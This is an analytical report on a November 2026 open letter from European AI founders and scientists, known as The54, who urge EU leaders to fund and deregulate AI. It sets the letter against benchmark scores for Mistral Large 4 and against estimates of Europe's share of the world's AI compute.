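# The November 2026 warning that Europe is falling behind the United States and China in AI

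## What the Financial Times reported and what the letter argued

On 18 November 2026 the *Financial Times* (FT), a British business newspaper, reported that more than 50 executives and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had written to the leaders of the European Union (EU). They warned that Europe would fall further behind the United States and China in advanced AI unless it did more. Fifty-nine European entrepreneurs and scientists, who call their group The54, signed the open letter, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). They want the EU to set aside money for AI in its next seven-year budget, simplify its rules for technology companies, and help young companies grow without moving to America.

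Much of the dispute over whether Europe is "behind" concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Building one takes a great deal of compute (the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and their processing capacity), while using one takes far less. A country can therefore trail badly in building frontier models and still have many firms that use them, and people who call Europe behind do not always mean the same thing.

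The evidence for what the FT printed comes from the letter and from news agencies that relayed the article. The fullest agency report is a Russian one, Prime's *FT: в ЕС опасаются отставания Европы от США и Китая в разработке ИИ* (2026). According to Prime, the executives and researchers asked the EU's two presidents to support the development of advanced AI in Europe. They warned that Europe risked losing its economic competitiveness and technological sovereignty, which is the ability to obtain, run and control a technology without permission from another state or a foreign company.

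Prime also reported that the European Commission plans to identify by December the most promising uses of AI in different parts of the economy, along with possible pilot projects and the models, chips and compute they would need. A final report and a new strategy should follow early in 2027. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already said that Europe does not need to lead in frontier models.

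The letter is broader than a plea to build frontier models, though anyone who saw only the secondhand reports would probably take it for one. A good part of it concerns company law, pension savings, employee shares and public purchasing, which would matter even to a European software firm that never trained a large model.

### The addressees, and who was afraid

The signatories addressed the letter to 29 people: the heads of state and government of all 27 member states, plus von der Leyen and António Costa. Prime names only the last two. Costa presides over the European Council, where the national leaders set the Union's political direction and priorities but do not pass laws. Von der Leyen heads the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes laws and budgets and runs most EU programmes. The national leaders matter here because their governments negotiate the long-term budget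 with the European Parliament.

The leaders had met in Dublin five days before the letter came out, for what Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) described as their first in-depth discussion of AI. Costa called afterwards for faster adoption of AI, fewer critical dependencies and more investment, and said the next long-term budget would play a decisive role. Von der Leyen presented a programme of seven AI gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres that the EU and its member states part-fund, and promised a wider financing proposal at the next meeting. The signatories were therefore pressing leaders who were already discussing AI to commit more money to it, although the letter's title suggests they were alerting leaders to the subject.

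Some coverage left unclear who was worried. Prime's headline translates roughly as "FT: in the EU they fear Europe's lag behind the US and China in developing AI". The Russian state broadcaster RT used nearly the same wording in *FT: в Евросоюзе опасаются отставания от США и Китая в сфере ИИ* (2026). The verb in both headlines has no subject, so the literal meaning is only that somebody in the EU is afraid, but a reader skimming them will think the EU itself is. Prime's first sentence corrects this by attributing the fear to representatives of the AI industry.

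Russian state media did not all take the same line. Sputnik's *英媒：歐盟業內人士擔憂在人工智能技術領域落後於美國和中國* (2026), a Chinese-language article relaying the same FT report, accurately uses "EU industry insiders" in its headline.

Attributing the warning to the EU as a whole would hide a disagreement about what Europe should be trying to do. Company heads and scientists fear that Europe is losing ground in advanced AI, but von der Leyen, the head of the EU's executive, doubts that Europe has to lead in it. EU officials do have worries of their own, as Costa's remark about dependencies shows. At the end of November, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months left to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

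### The signatories and what they stand to gain

The name The54 comes from a plan for 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, matching the number of EU member states. The group ended up larger, and Kostanic (2026), in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, counts 30 entrepreneurs and 29 scientists, with every EU country represented. The group's web page still displays "27" and "27" above a letter whose opening line gives the number of leaders as 59. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, in *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026), reported that 54 people had signed. The FT's "more than 50" is consistent with both 54 and 59.

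Several of the entrepreneurs run well-known AI companies. Mati Staniszewski heads ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic speech. Anton Osika heads Lovable, whose product builds software from plain-language instructions, and Jarosław Kutyłowski heads the translation company DeepL. Octave Klaba founded the French cloud provider OVHcloud. Others work in fields less related to AI, such as Rafał Brzoska of the parcel company InPost.

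The scientists include Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and led AI research at Meta for years, and Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on growth through innovation. Sepp Hochreiter and Bernhard Schölkopf, prominent machine-learning researchers, also signed. Some of the scientists also have roles in companies. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, and Max Welling, a professor in Amsterdam, founded CuspAI, a start-up that uses AI to look for new materials.

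The group behind the letter calls itself an informal, non-partisan collective. The organisers personally invited people for their record in building technology companies or in AI research, and the list is closed to new names, according to *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (IO+, 2026), which cites the group's website. The letter is therefore good evidence of what 59 accomplished people were willing to sign, but not of how many European researchers or founders share the view. It has supporters outside the list (Rzeczpospolita mentions Sebastian Kondracki, a co-creator of the Polish language model Bielik), but presumably some people would have declined to sign.

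Accounts of who started it differ slightly, though both could be true. Rzeczpospolita credits Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw who directs the IDEAS Research Institute. Kostanic describes Sankowski as part of the small core that started it, and Sankowski told Kostanic that the group currently has no single leader or spokesperson.

The dates differ too, by almost five weeks. The letter's web page is marked "Published 15 October 2026", but the press treated the letter as new on Wednesday 18 November. Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026) appeared that day, as did *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn* by Stanciuc (2026), who received the text from the signatories' press office. The group probably settled the text in October and held it until leaders were about to discuss money, though this is a guess.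 Rzeczpospolita notes that the release came just before a special summit on 26 and 27 November about the long-term budget, which Sankowski called the real test of Europe's declarations.

Polish prime minister Donald Tusk responded to the letter immediately, asking other European leaders to join The54's initiative. He also announced a high-level AI summit in Warsaw for early 2027. Interia Biznes, in *Donald Tusk zapowiada szczyt w Warszawie. "Rewolucja AI nie będzie czekać"*, presented the summit as a reply to the experts' appeal, while Rzeczpospolita wrote only that the two coincided.

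Most of the signatories would gain if leaders did as they ask. They want the EU to spend its existing IT budgets on European AI providers, and DeepL, ElevenLabs and OVHcloud supply AI or the computing behind it. They want pension funds and insurers to invest savings in growing European technology companies, and many signatories run such companies. The scientists ask for heavily funded AI institutes, and Sankowski already directs a research institute in the field.

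None of this makes their claims false. A founder who has tried to raise a large funding round in Europe knows the obstacles better than most economists do, and Europe's share of the world's compute doesn't depend on who cites it. Self-interest deserves more weight when the signatories move from describing the problem to proposing remedies. A preference for European suppliers would bring their companies revenue whether or not it narrowed the gap with America. A public office that had to pass over a better or cheaper foreign product would get a worse one or pay more, which the signatories don't discuss.

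Commercial interest explains Aghion's signature less well than it explains most of the others. The economist had been making a similar case for months. In July, Aghion told the German broadcaster DW that better research funding and more venture capital could help Europe catch up (DW, *AI*, 2026). In September, Aghion joined the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others in publishing a strategy with a target of 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one…*, 2026).

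### The five demands

The signatories call their demands priorities and give each a chapter. In short:

1. Simplification. Go beyond the first Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law, with further and binding cuts. Create a "28th regime", a single optional set of company rules alongside the 27 national ones, and treat employee stock options the same way in every country.
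2. Scaling. Steer pension and insurance savings into funds for scale-ups, which are young companies that have a working product and need large sums to grow. Finish the single market for capital, have governments act as large early customers, and open up more data.
3. Investment. Reserve money for AI in the next research programme and in the European Competitiveness Fund, the industrial investment fund proposed within the 2028–2034 budget. Until then, direct EU IT spending to European AI providers.
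4. Institutions. Set up independent flagship institutes for AI, with lasting joint funding from the EU and its member states, on the model of the existing ELLIS Institutes.
5. Strategy. Adopt a standing agenda with published targets for investment, compute, talent and adoption, which national leaders would review every year.

Little of this is new, and the signatories mainly add their names and the timing. IO+ points out that Vittorio Colao, a former Italian minister, had called in October for a 28th regime and more computing capacity.

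The letter calls for funding "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing" that should draw in a multiple of that amount from private investors, but it gives no sum. The omission is a little odd, because von der Leyen had told reporters in Dublin that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider aims in technological sovereignty, and one of the signatories had just co-written a strategy with a numerical goal for compute. The fifth demand is for leaders to publish targets, but it includes none. Perhaps the 59 signatories could agree that the figure should be large but not on what it should be. Without a figure, a government could announce almost any AI budget line and describe it as an answer to the letter.

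The letter's only financial comparison sets the EU's "tens of billions of euros" for gigafactories against the "hundreds of billions of dollars" that American companies are investing in AI infrastructure this year. This is a rough measure of the gap. Von der Leyen expected the EU to "mobilise" about €30 billion for the seven gigafactories, and in Brussels that word normally covers both private and public money, so the EU's own contribution is probably smaller than the letter implies. The American figure is private spending in a single year, and some of it pays for data centres in Europe. The comparison also leaves out European companies' own spending. Better accounting would likely still show a difference of roughly ten to one, but the letter's figures are too loose to establish it.

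### The argument as a set of premises

The letter is an appeal rather than a proof, but one can reconstruct its reasoning as five premises leading to the conclusion that EU leaders should adopt the five measures now. Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise.

1. *Europe competes with a fraction of its rivals' capital, compute and scaling capacity.* This is the easiest premise to test. For capital, one would compare yearly investment in AI companies and data centres in the EU, the United States and China, counted in the same way. For compute there are two shares to find: the AI chips located in Europe, and the AI chips that European organisations control. An American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt belongs to the first and not to the second. Scaling capacity has no natural unit, though one could count how many start-ups reach the largest funding rounds and how many of them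 move abroad to do so. "A fraction" is also a very forgiving term. It covers a half and a fiftieth, and these would call for quite different policies.

2. *The gap widens every quarter.* Testing this takes a series of measurements over time, and a decision about what a gap is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American compute grows from 100 units to 200 while Europe's grows from 10 to 25. The distance between them has widened, from 90 units to 175. The ratio has narrowed, from ten to one down to eight to one. Both descriptions are correct, and each side of the debate can pick the one it likes. There is a further wrinkle. In the letter proper, the widening gap is in capital, compute and scaling capacity, whereas the introduction on the group's web page has it widening in talent, companies and technological sovereignty. Nobody measures sovereignty by the quarter, so the phrase is best read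 as "steadily".

3. *If Europe loses this contest, it loses its technological sovereignty, its competitiveness and its power to shape the future by its own values.* No present-day statistic can settle a claim about what would follow from a defeat. The useful evidence is indirect: cases in which a foreign government or company has cut off a technology or threatened to, the cost to European users of switching supplier, and the quality of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For competitiveness, the question is whether firms that buy their AI from abroad do worse than firms in the countries that make it. Von der Leyen's position bears directly on this premise. If most of the economic gain comes from using AI, Europe could trail in building it and lose rather little income, while remaining exposed to whoever supplies it. Sovereignty and competitiveness might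 then come apart, although the signatories treat them as one loss.

4. *The 2028–2034 budget is the last chance before 2035.* The signatories put this bluntly: "What is not secured in this budget will not exist before 2035." It is a claim about EU procedure and about where else money could come from, so the evidence lies in the budget rules, in what the EU has done with earlier budgets once they were running, and in national and private funds. On the literal wording, a single large AI programme that the EU started partway through a budget period would count against it. A weaker version, that money is much harder to find later, could survive such a case.

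5. *The five measures would close the gap.* Here the letter offers the least support and the argument needs the most. It is not enough to show that Europe has more rules or less venture capital than America; the difference has to be a cause of the gap, and one that these measures would remove. Evidence might come from founders who moved to the United States and their reasons for going, from countries that changed their treatment of stock options or pension investment, and from the record of the ELLIS Institutes in keeping researchers in Europe. Scale matters as well.

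The letter doesn't say how much the EU should spend on AI or how much private investment that spending would attract, so the scale of the proposal can't be determined from it. If the EU set aside *A* euros for AI over the seven-year budget, and each public euro attracted *m* euros of private investment, the average yearly total would be *A*(1 + *m*)/7. For example, an allocation of €70 billion would yield €50 billion a year if each public euro attracted four private euros, but €20 billion if it attracted only one. Both totals are below the hundreds of billions a year that the signatories attribute to American companies, and any private money that would have arrived anyway should not count.

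Some of the letter's premises matter more to its argument than others. If the gap were large but not growing, Europe would still have reason to act, but less reason to hurry. The same would be true if the EU could find money after 2028. The argument is weakest on whether the five measures would work. Even if Europe is as far behind as the signatories believe and has as much to lose, these could be the wrong measures, or the right ones at a tenth of the size required.

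## How far European AI models trail the best

The signatories judge Europe's position mainly by its capital, compute and capacity to scale companies. Independent tests of AI models bear more directly on whether Europe is behind. The strongest general-purpose model from an EU developer is Mistral Large 4, which the Paris company Mistral previewed on 6 October 2026. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that it ranked as the best model from outside the United States and China. It is still far behind the leading American models, though the size of the gap depends considerably on the measure.

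### Gap and lag

A gap is the difference in score between two models on the same test on the same date. A lag is the number of months between a leading model first reaching a score and a European model matching it.

If the leaders improve at a steady pace, the gap is roughly that pace multiplied by the lag. The gap and the lag can therefore move in opposite directions. To use invented numbers, if the leaders gain one point a month and Europe's best model is ten months behind, the gap is ten points. If two years later the leaders gain three points a month and the lag has halved to five months, the gap has grown to fifteen points.

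When a test becomes too easy, the gap in scores shrinks, even if the followers are as many months behind the leaders as ever. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that leading models all score above 88% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which leaves them little room to raise their scores further.

A hospital choosing a model this month should care about the gap in capability, because it wants to know what the weaker model can't do. The lag matters more to a government that wants to know how long a home-grown equivalent would take.

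### Scores in late 2026

The most widely quoted ranking is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests on models. Version 5, published on 27 October, averages nine tests in four equally weighted areas: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The scores below come from October and November. A small revision of the index during that period changed some of them by about a point.

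| Model | Developer | Can anyone download it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | No | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, US | No | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, US | No | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Not by 27 October | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Yes | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Yes | 26 |

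Voss gives Fable's score as 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) confirms that Fable ranks first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Astra's score of 62 is calculated by adding the five-point gain reported there to its predecessor's 57. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the same two models lead a separate index from the research group Epoch AI.

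Mistral Large 4 is 39 points behind the best American model. It is 20 points behind the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not released when Artificial Analysis scored it, and 6 points behind the best Chinese models that anyone could download, which scored 32. The 20-point gap is the better measure of how far ahead Chinese developers are, because withholding a model's weights does not make its developer less capable. The 6-point gap is more relevant to a European company that wants to run a model on its own servers.

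These gaps depend heavily on the choice of tests. In early October, the preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the same index, ranking 64th among 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). On version 5 the preview scored 25, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). The gap between them grew from 20 points to 33 in three weeks, though neither model had changed. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points in the switch to version 5.

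Tests with secret questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. Open-weight models may have fallen so far because their developers had trained them, deliberately or not, on material resembling the old public tests. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on two tests that, judging by the published weights, aren't part of the secret 60%: HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, in which a model carries out scientific research tasks at a command line. Open-weight models seem to be worse at this sort of work, which the older index hardly tested.

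Mistral does worst in science. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, broke Large 4's result down by area and found scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The same calculation, using Opus 5.5's published test scores, gives that model about 60 in science. By these figures, Europe's best model is passable for office work but poor for research.

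The index underrates Mistral in one respect, because its tests are mostly in English and Artificial Analysis scores other languages separately. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) notes that Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU. A ministry working in Estonian might well rank these models differently, although the American models also work in languages other than English.

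LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the cost of running Mistral Large 4 its biggest flaw at launch. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page lists the final version at $2.06 per index task, down from $4.21 for the preview. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 per task and scored 55, about twice Mistral's score. Customers who choose Mistral at that price want something other than test performance, most likely the right to download and keep the model.

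Mistral itself rates Large 4 more highly. At launch it wrote that the model was "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe", but on version 5 of the index the preview only tied with Muse Spark Open, from the American company Meta. When Mistral released the weights at the end of October, it called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. The top open-weight score that week on FrontierCode, the private coding test that carries the most weight in the index, was DeepSeek's 28%, though other coding tests may favour Mistral. Mistral's firmest claim is in cybersecurity, where Large 4 scored 50 on a specialised index from Artificial Analysis, but a smaller Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, also scored 50.

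### The lag since 2024

Measuring a lag requires a scale that stays the same for years, but the Intelligence Index's scale has changed. Mistral Small 4 scored 27 on it in March 2026, according to an Artificial Analysis post copied on OKX, and scores 4 today. Epoch AI's index is more suitable because it combines results from many tests into one score per model, allowing for how hard each test is, on a scale that Globaia says has two fixed points: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a lag is fairly easy to work out.

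Take Mistral Large 2, the company's flagship of July 2024. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2* page gives it 128.

1. The leaders gained 20 points in the 14 months between the two fixed points, or about 1.4 points a month.
2. Mistral's 128 is 2 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 2 ÷ 1.4 is about 1.4 months.
3. Counting back from 20 June 2024, the leaders would have passed 128 in early May.
4. Mistral Large 2 came out on 24 July, so its lag was about two and a half months.

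This estimate is uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for the model's score is 122 to 131, which by the same calculation gives a lag of between two weeks and nearly seven months. Progress before the spring of 2024 may also have been slower than 1.4 points a month, which would raise the upper end.

A different scale points towards that upper end. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek V3 surpassed every earlier open-weight model in December 2024 and matched Claude 3 Opus, which was released that March. If those earlier models included Mistral Large 2, then Mistral was still behind Claude 3 Opus in July, a lag of at least four and a half months.

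Only a minimum can be estimated for Large 4's lag. When it was released, several Chinese open-weight models were ahead of it, and they themselves trailed the American leaders. In mid-2026 yaroslavvb estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by two to three and a half months. Using a home-made scale with no upper limit, datamager found that open models had reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after its release. Large 4 came out later than the models that beat it and scored lower, so its lag must be longer than theirs. It is at least two to three months and probably a good deal longer, because both estimates predate version 5, which rates open-weight models less favourably.

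Mistral's lag has probably grown since mid-2024, though the estimated ranges overlap, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Direct comparisons with other models are more telling than these estimates. In July 2024 the leading model's score was within the margin of error around Mistral's. In November 2026 Mistral's flagship scores ten points below Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models. Over the same period the best open-weight models, most of them recently Chinese, went from nearly ten months behind to about three, if the older tests are reliable.

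This evidence, however, counts against the letter's claim that the gap widens every quarter. Mistral's next-best model, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the current index, so at the start of October Europe's best model was more than 50 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The launch of Large 4 cut the gap to a little over 30 points, and Fable 5.2 pushed it back up to 39 in November. Europe has only one serious contender, so whether the gap narrows or widens in any single quarter depends mostly on whether Mistral released a model. Artificial Analysis has started a second measure, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, to put models released years apart on one scale. Two or three years of its results would be a fair test of the claim.

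### Ecosia's change of supplier

Ecosia, a Berlin search company that spends its profits on planting trees, moved its chatbot from OpenAI to Mistral in May 2026. It presented the switch as a choice for greener and more private AI from an almost entirely European supply chain, according to Fi Projekt's *Ecosia i Mistral AI se udružili* (2026). Five months later it left Mistral, and it now uses three families of Chinese open-weight models (Qwen, GLM and Kimi), which it gets through Melious, a European AI platform.

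Christian Kroll, Ecosia's founder and chief executive, explained the decision in an interview with Politico, which 杨 (2026) relayed in *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型*. Kroll was disappointed in the quality of Mistral's model and considered it a full year behind competitors. Ecosia had also run into overloaded servers and other technical problems. He also objected that France gets much of its electricity from nuclear power, and he didn't regard Mistral as truly sovereign because it depends on international investors. Kroll said the new arrangement halved Ecosia's costs and worked better.

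The complaints about quality and price agree with the independent tests. The "full year" claim is harder to check. Large 4 had been out for only two days when the story broke, so Kroll was presumably judging an earlier, much weaker Mistral model. Overloaded servers can make even an excellent model slow or unreliable to use, so the complaint about servers may reflect Mistral's computing capacity more than its research.

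The remaining reasons are weaker. Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, thought it was presumptuous for a German company to object to French nuclear power, given how Germany makes its own electricity. Nuclear plants emit very little carbon, so the objection makes sense only for someone who opposes nuclear power on grounds other than emissions. And if foreign shareholders disqualify Mistral, it is odd to replace it with models from companies in China. Kroll would presumably answer that a downloaded model runs on European machines whoever made it, but Mistral also publishes weights that can be downloaded.

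Mistral appears not to have replied in public. Two days earlier, at the launch of Large 4, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had rejected the idea that Europe can't compete in AI and pointed to the model's cybersecurity results.

The loss of one customer is weak evidence, and in September Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, announced a partnership with Mistral. Mozilla cited competition and users' choice among AI providers, and didn't base its case on Mistral having the best model. Mistral sells itself in a similar way. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Ecosia's departure hurts Mistral because Ecosia also had reasons beyond model quality to choose it. Ecosia wanted a European supplier, but within half a year of getting one, it found the Chinese alternative better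 and cheaper.

Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page lists eleven models that Mistral serves to its customers, including GLM-5.2, from Z.ai in China.

### The 35 national language models

A harsher judgement of European models comes from inside The54. According to the headline of Kostanic's interview with Piotr Sankowski, the Warsaw computer scientist who helped start the group, Europe has 35 national language models and none of them is competitive. The number probably comes from Sankowski, but the headline doesn't name the models or a test, so 35 is best treated as an informal count.

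The count of 35 depends on which countries it covers and what qualifies as a separate model. The EU has 27 members, so either some countries have several models or the count extends to non-members. Both are plausible, since Poland has at least two models, Bielik and the government-backed PLLuM, and Switzerland, a non-member, has one called Apertus. Some models are also built on others. Bielik is based on an open-weight model from Mistral, and Bulgaria's BgGPT on one from Google. Counting only models trained from scratch would give a total below 35, while counting every size and version would give a far higher one.

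"Competitive" is just as vague. If it means matching Claude Fable 5.2 at coding or physics, none of the 35 models is competitive. But teams usually build national models for narrower purposes, such as handling official documents in a language that foreign developers neglect, and there is little independent evidence of whether the models are competitive at those. Artificial Analysis's multilingual index covers sixteen languages, only six of which are official EU languages (English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish). It omits Polish, Bulgarian and Greek, so it would not show whether a model was the best in the world at Bulgarian.

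Sankowski's complaint about national silos and duplicated research doesn't depend on the exact figure. Training a large model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks. Mistral used about 3,800 for Large 4, according to Maier, and 商傳媒 puts the duration at roughly two months. Divided among 35 projects, those chips would come to about 109 each, enough for a decent small model but far too few for a frontier one. Since Europe holds only a small share of the world's AI compute, splitting it 35 ways looks like a poor way to reach the frontier, though it may be a good way to get software that writes correct Slovenian. The signatories want frontier models, and the figure of 35 suits their case for joint European institutes.

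### Which models count as European

So far "European" has meant that a company based in the EU trained the model and controls it. Other definitions give other rankings.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its researchers there and in California develop Gemini. Gemini 4 Carbon does not count as European for the letter's purposes, because Britain has left the EU and DeepMind's American parent company, Alphabet, decides who may use Gemini and on what terms. If the model did count because many of the people who build it work in Europe, Europe would be five points behind the leader instead of 39. DeepMind is still evidence that Europe has the people to do frontier research, which has gone on in London for more than a decade, mostly under American ownership.

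Mistral counts as European by most definitions. It is a French company, and it trained Large 4 in its own European data centres. The chips came from Nvidia, an American firm, and the investors in its September funding round included Samsung, from South Korea. Kroll's definition excludes Mistral on those grounds, but a definition that strict would also exclude nearly every technology company in Europe that has raised a lot of money.

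Several companies whose heads signed the letter do well in fields the Intelligence Index doesn't cover. DeepL, in Cologne, trains its own translation models and has long been among the best at translation. ElevenLabs has a similar standing in synthetic speech. It was founded by two Poles, though it operates largely from London and New York. Because of such firms, it is more accurate to say that Europe trails in general-purpose models than in AI as a whole. It is uncertain how long these specialists can keep their lead, because general-purpose models can also translate and generate speech, and they are improving quickly.

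Lovable, in Stockholm, has a popular AI product for building software, but it runs on models that Lovable buys from American developers such as Anthropic. Its success therefore adds nothing to Europe's place in a ranking of models. People who think the profits lie in using AI will count Lovable as evidence that Europe is doing fine, but those worried about sovereignty will be concerned that it relies on American suppliers.

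AMI Labs, the Paris company that Yann LeCun chairs, has no score because it isn't trying to build a language model. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and LeCun has argued for years that this won't lead to human-like intelligence. AMI Labs works instead on "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict how physical surroundings will change. If LeCun is right, the rankings measure progress on an approach that won't reach human-like intelligence, and Europe's 39 points matter less than they seem to. But language models have kept improving fast, so a European government that counted on AMI Labs to close the gap would, for now, be betting on a different approach.

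## Europe's share of the world's AI computing power

Mistral probably trails the leaders partly because it has far fewer chips. It trained Large 4 on about 3,800, whereas Colossus, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's AI company, already used 200,000 in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Europe as a whole has about 5% of the world's AI compute by the usual estimate, compared with 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. The European figure is the least certain of the three and depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user.

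### How researchers estimate a region's compute

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million.

H100-equivalents are better suited to comparing regions' capacity for training models than their capacity for running them, because the conversion is based on arithmetic speed. China probably bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American export rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts these as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, because each does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth and, according to ChinaTalk, may outperform the H100 at running finished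 models.

Epoch AI estimates the world total from chip sales. For Nvidia, it divides the AI chip revenue the company reports each quarter by estimated prices. To use invented numbers, $30 billion of revenue at $30,000 a chip means a million chips. Epoch AI can check the result against Nvidia's disclosure that it shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation up to October 2025. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips, which rest on indirect evidence.

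Listing known data centres is one way to find out where the chips end up, which sales alone don't show. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers 500 of them, with their owners, cost and power needs. Such a list misses sites whose owners don't disclose them, a particular problem in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), America's central bank, used Epoch AI's data and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

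Customs records also help locate chips, though smuggling distorts them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

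### What the estimates show

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, using customs records and data on domestic production, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, including Japan, the Gulf states, India and Europe. The estimate excludes older chips, but this hardly matters because capacity has grown so fast that most of it is less than two years old.

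Epoch AI's summary of those results gives no share for the EU. The 5% that often appears beside the 72% comes from other sources, though some attribute it to Epoch AI. The bank MUFG, in *The AI Weekly* (2026), credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve for a split of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and under 5% for the EU. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, writes that Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI compute, and Stanciuc gives about 5% of AI data centre capacity. Some of these sources probably rely on the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

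Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, also uses roughly 5% but labels it an assumption. Its "Europe" includes Norway and Britain, so the EU's share would be lower. Its other figures imply a European share below 5%. It projects that European AI data centres will reach about 2 gigawatts of power by the end of 2026, and puts the world total at about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year. If the world total grows 2.2-fold in 2026, the forecast's current rate, it will reach 66 gigawatts by the end of the year, and Europe will have 3% of it. The forecast notes that its list of sites may be incomplete, so 5% could still be right. Anything from 3% to 7% seems defensible.

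China's share is also uncertain. Measured in gigawatts, it is 11.5%, but in H100-equivalents it is only about 5%, according to Europe 2031, because Chinese chips need more electricity to do the same work. The choice of unit hardly affects the comparison between Europe and the United States, which use the same hardware.

Analysts put Europe's share at 6 to 7% in early 2025. A fall to 5% would support the signatories' claim that Europe is losing ground, but a change that small is within the estimates' margin of error. Europe 2031 forecasts that the share will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall to slightly above 5% in 2031. If that is right, Europe's computing power will grow relative to the rest of the world's for two years, but the absolute gap will keep widening. The American share was about three-quarters in Epoch AI's data for May 2025. The October 2026 figure of 72% comes from a different method,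 so it isn't good evidence of a decline.

### Location, ownership and access

Most of these figures count compute by location rather than by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share nearly equals the American share by location, but only by coincidence, since these companies also build abroad and other companies own chips in America. The five companies own some of the compute in Europe, so Europeans probably own less than 5% of the world's AI compute, unless European companies have a great many chips abroad.

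European companies can use more computing power than Europe contains, because they can rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Colossus 1, for instance, belongs to Musk's company SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. A start-up in Lyon can rent chips in Virginia if the American supplier is willing and allowed to rent them out, and for most purposes they will work as well as chips in Lyon would. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so China's share by location understates what its developers can use.

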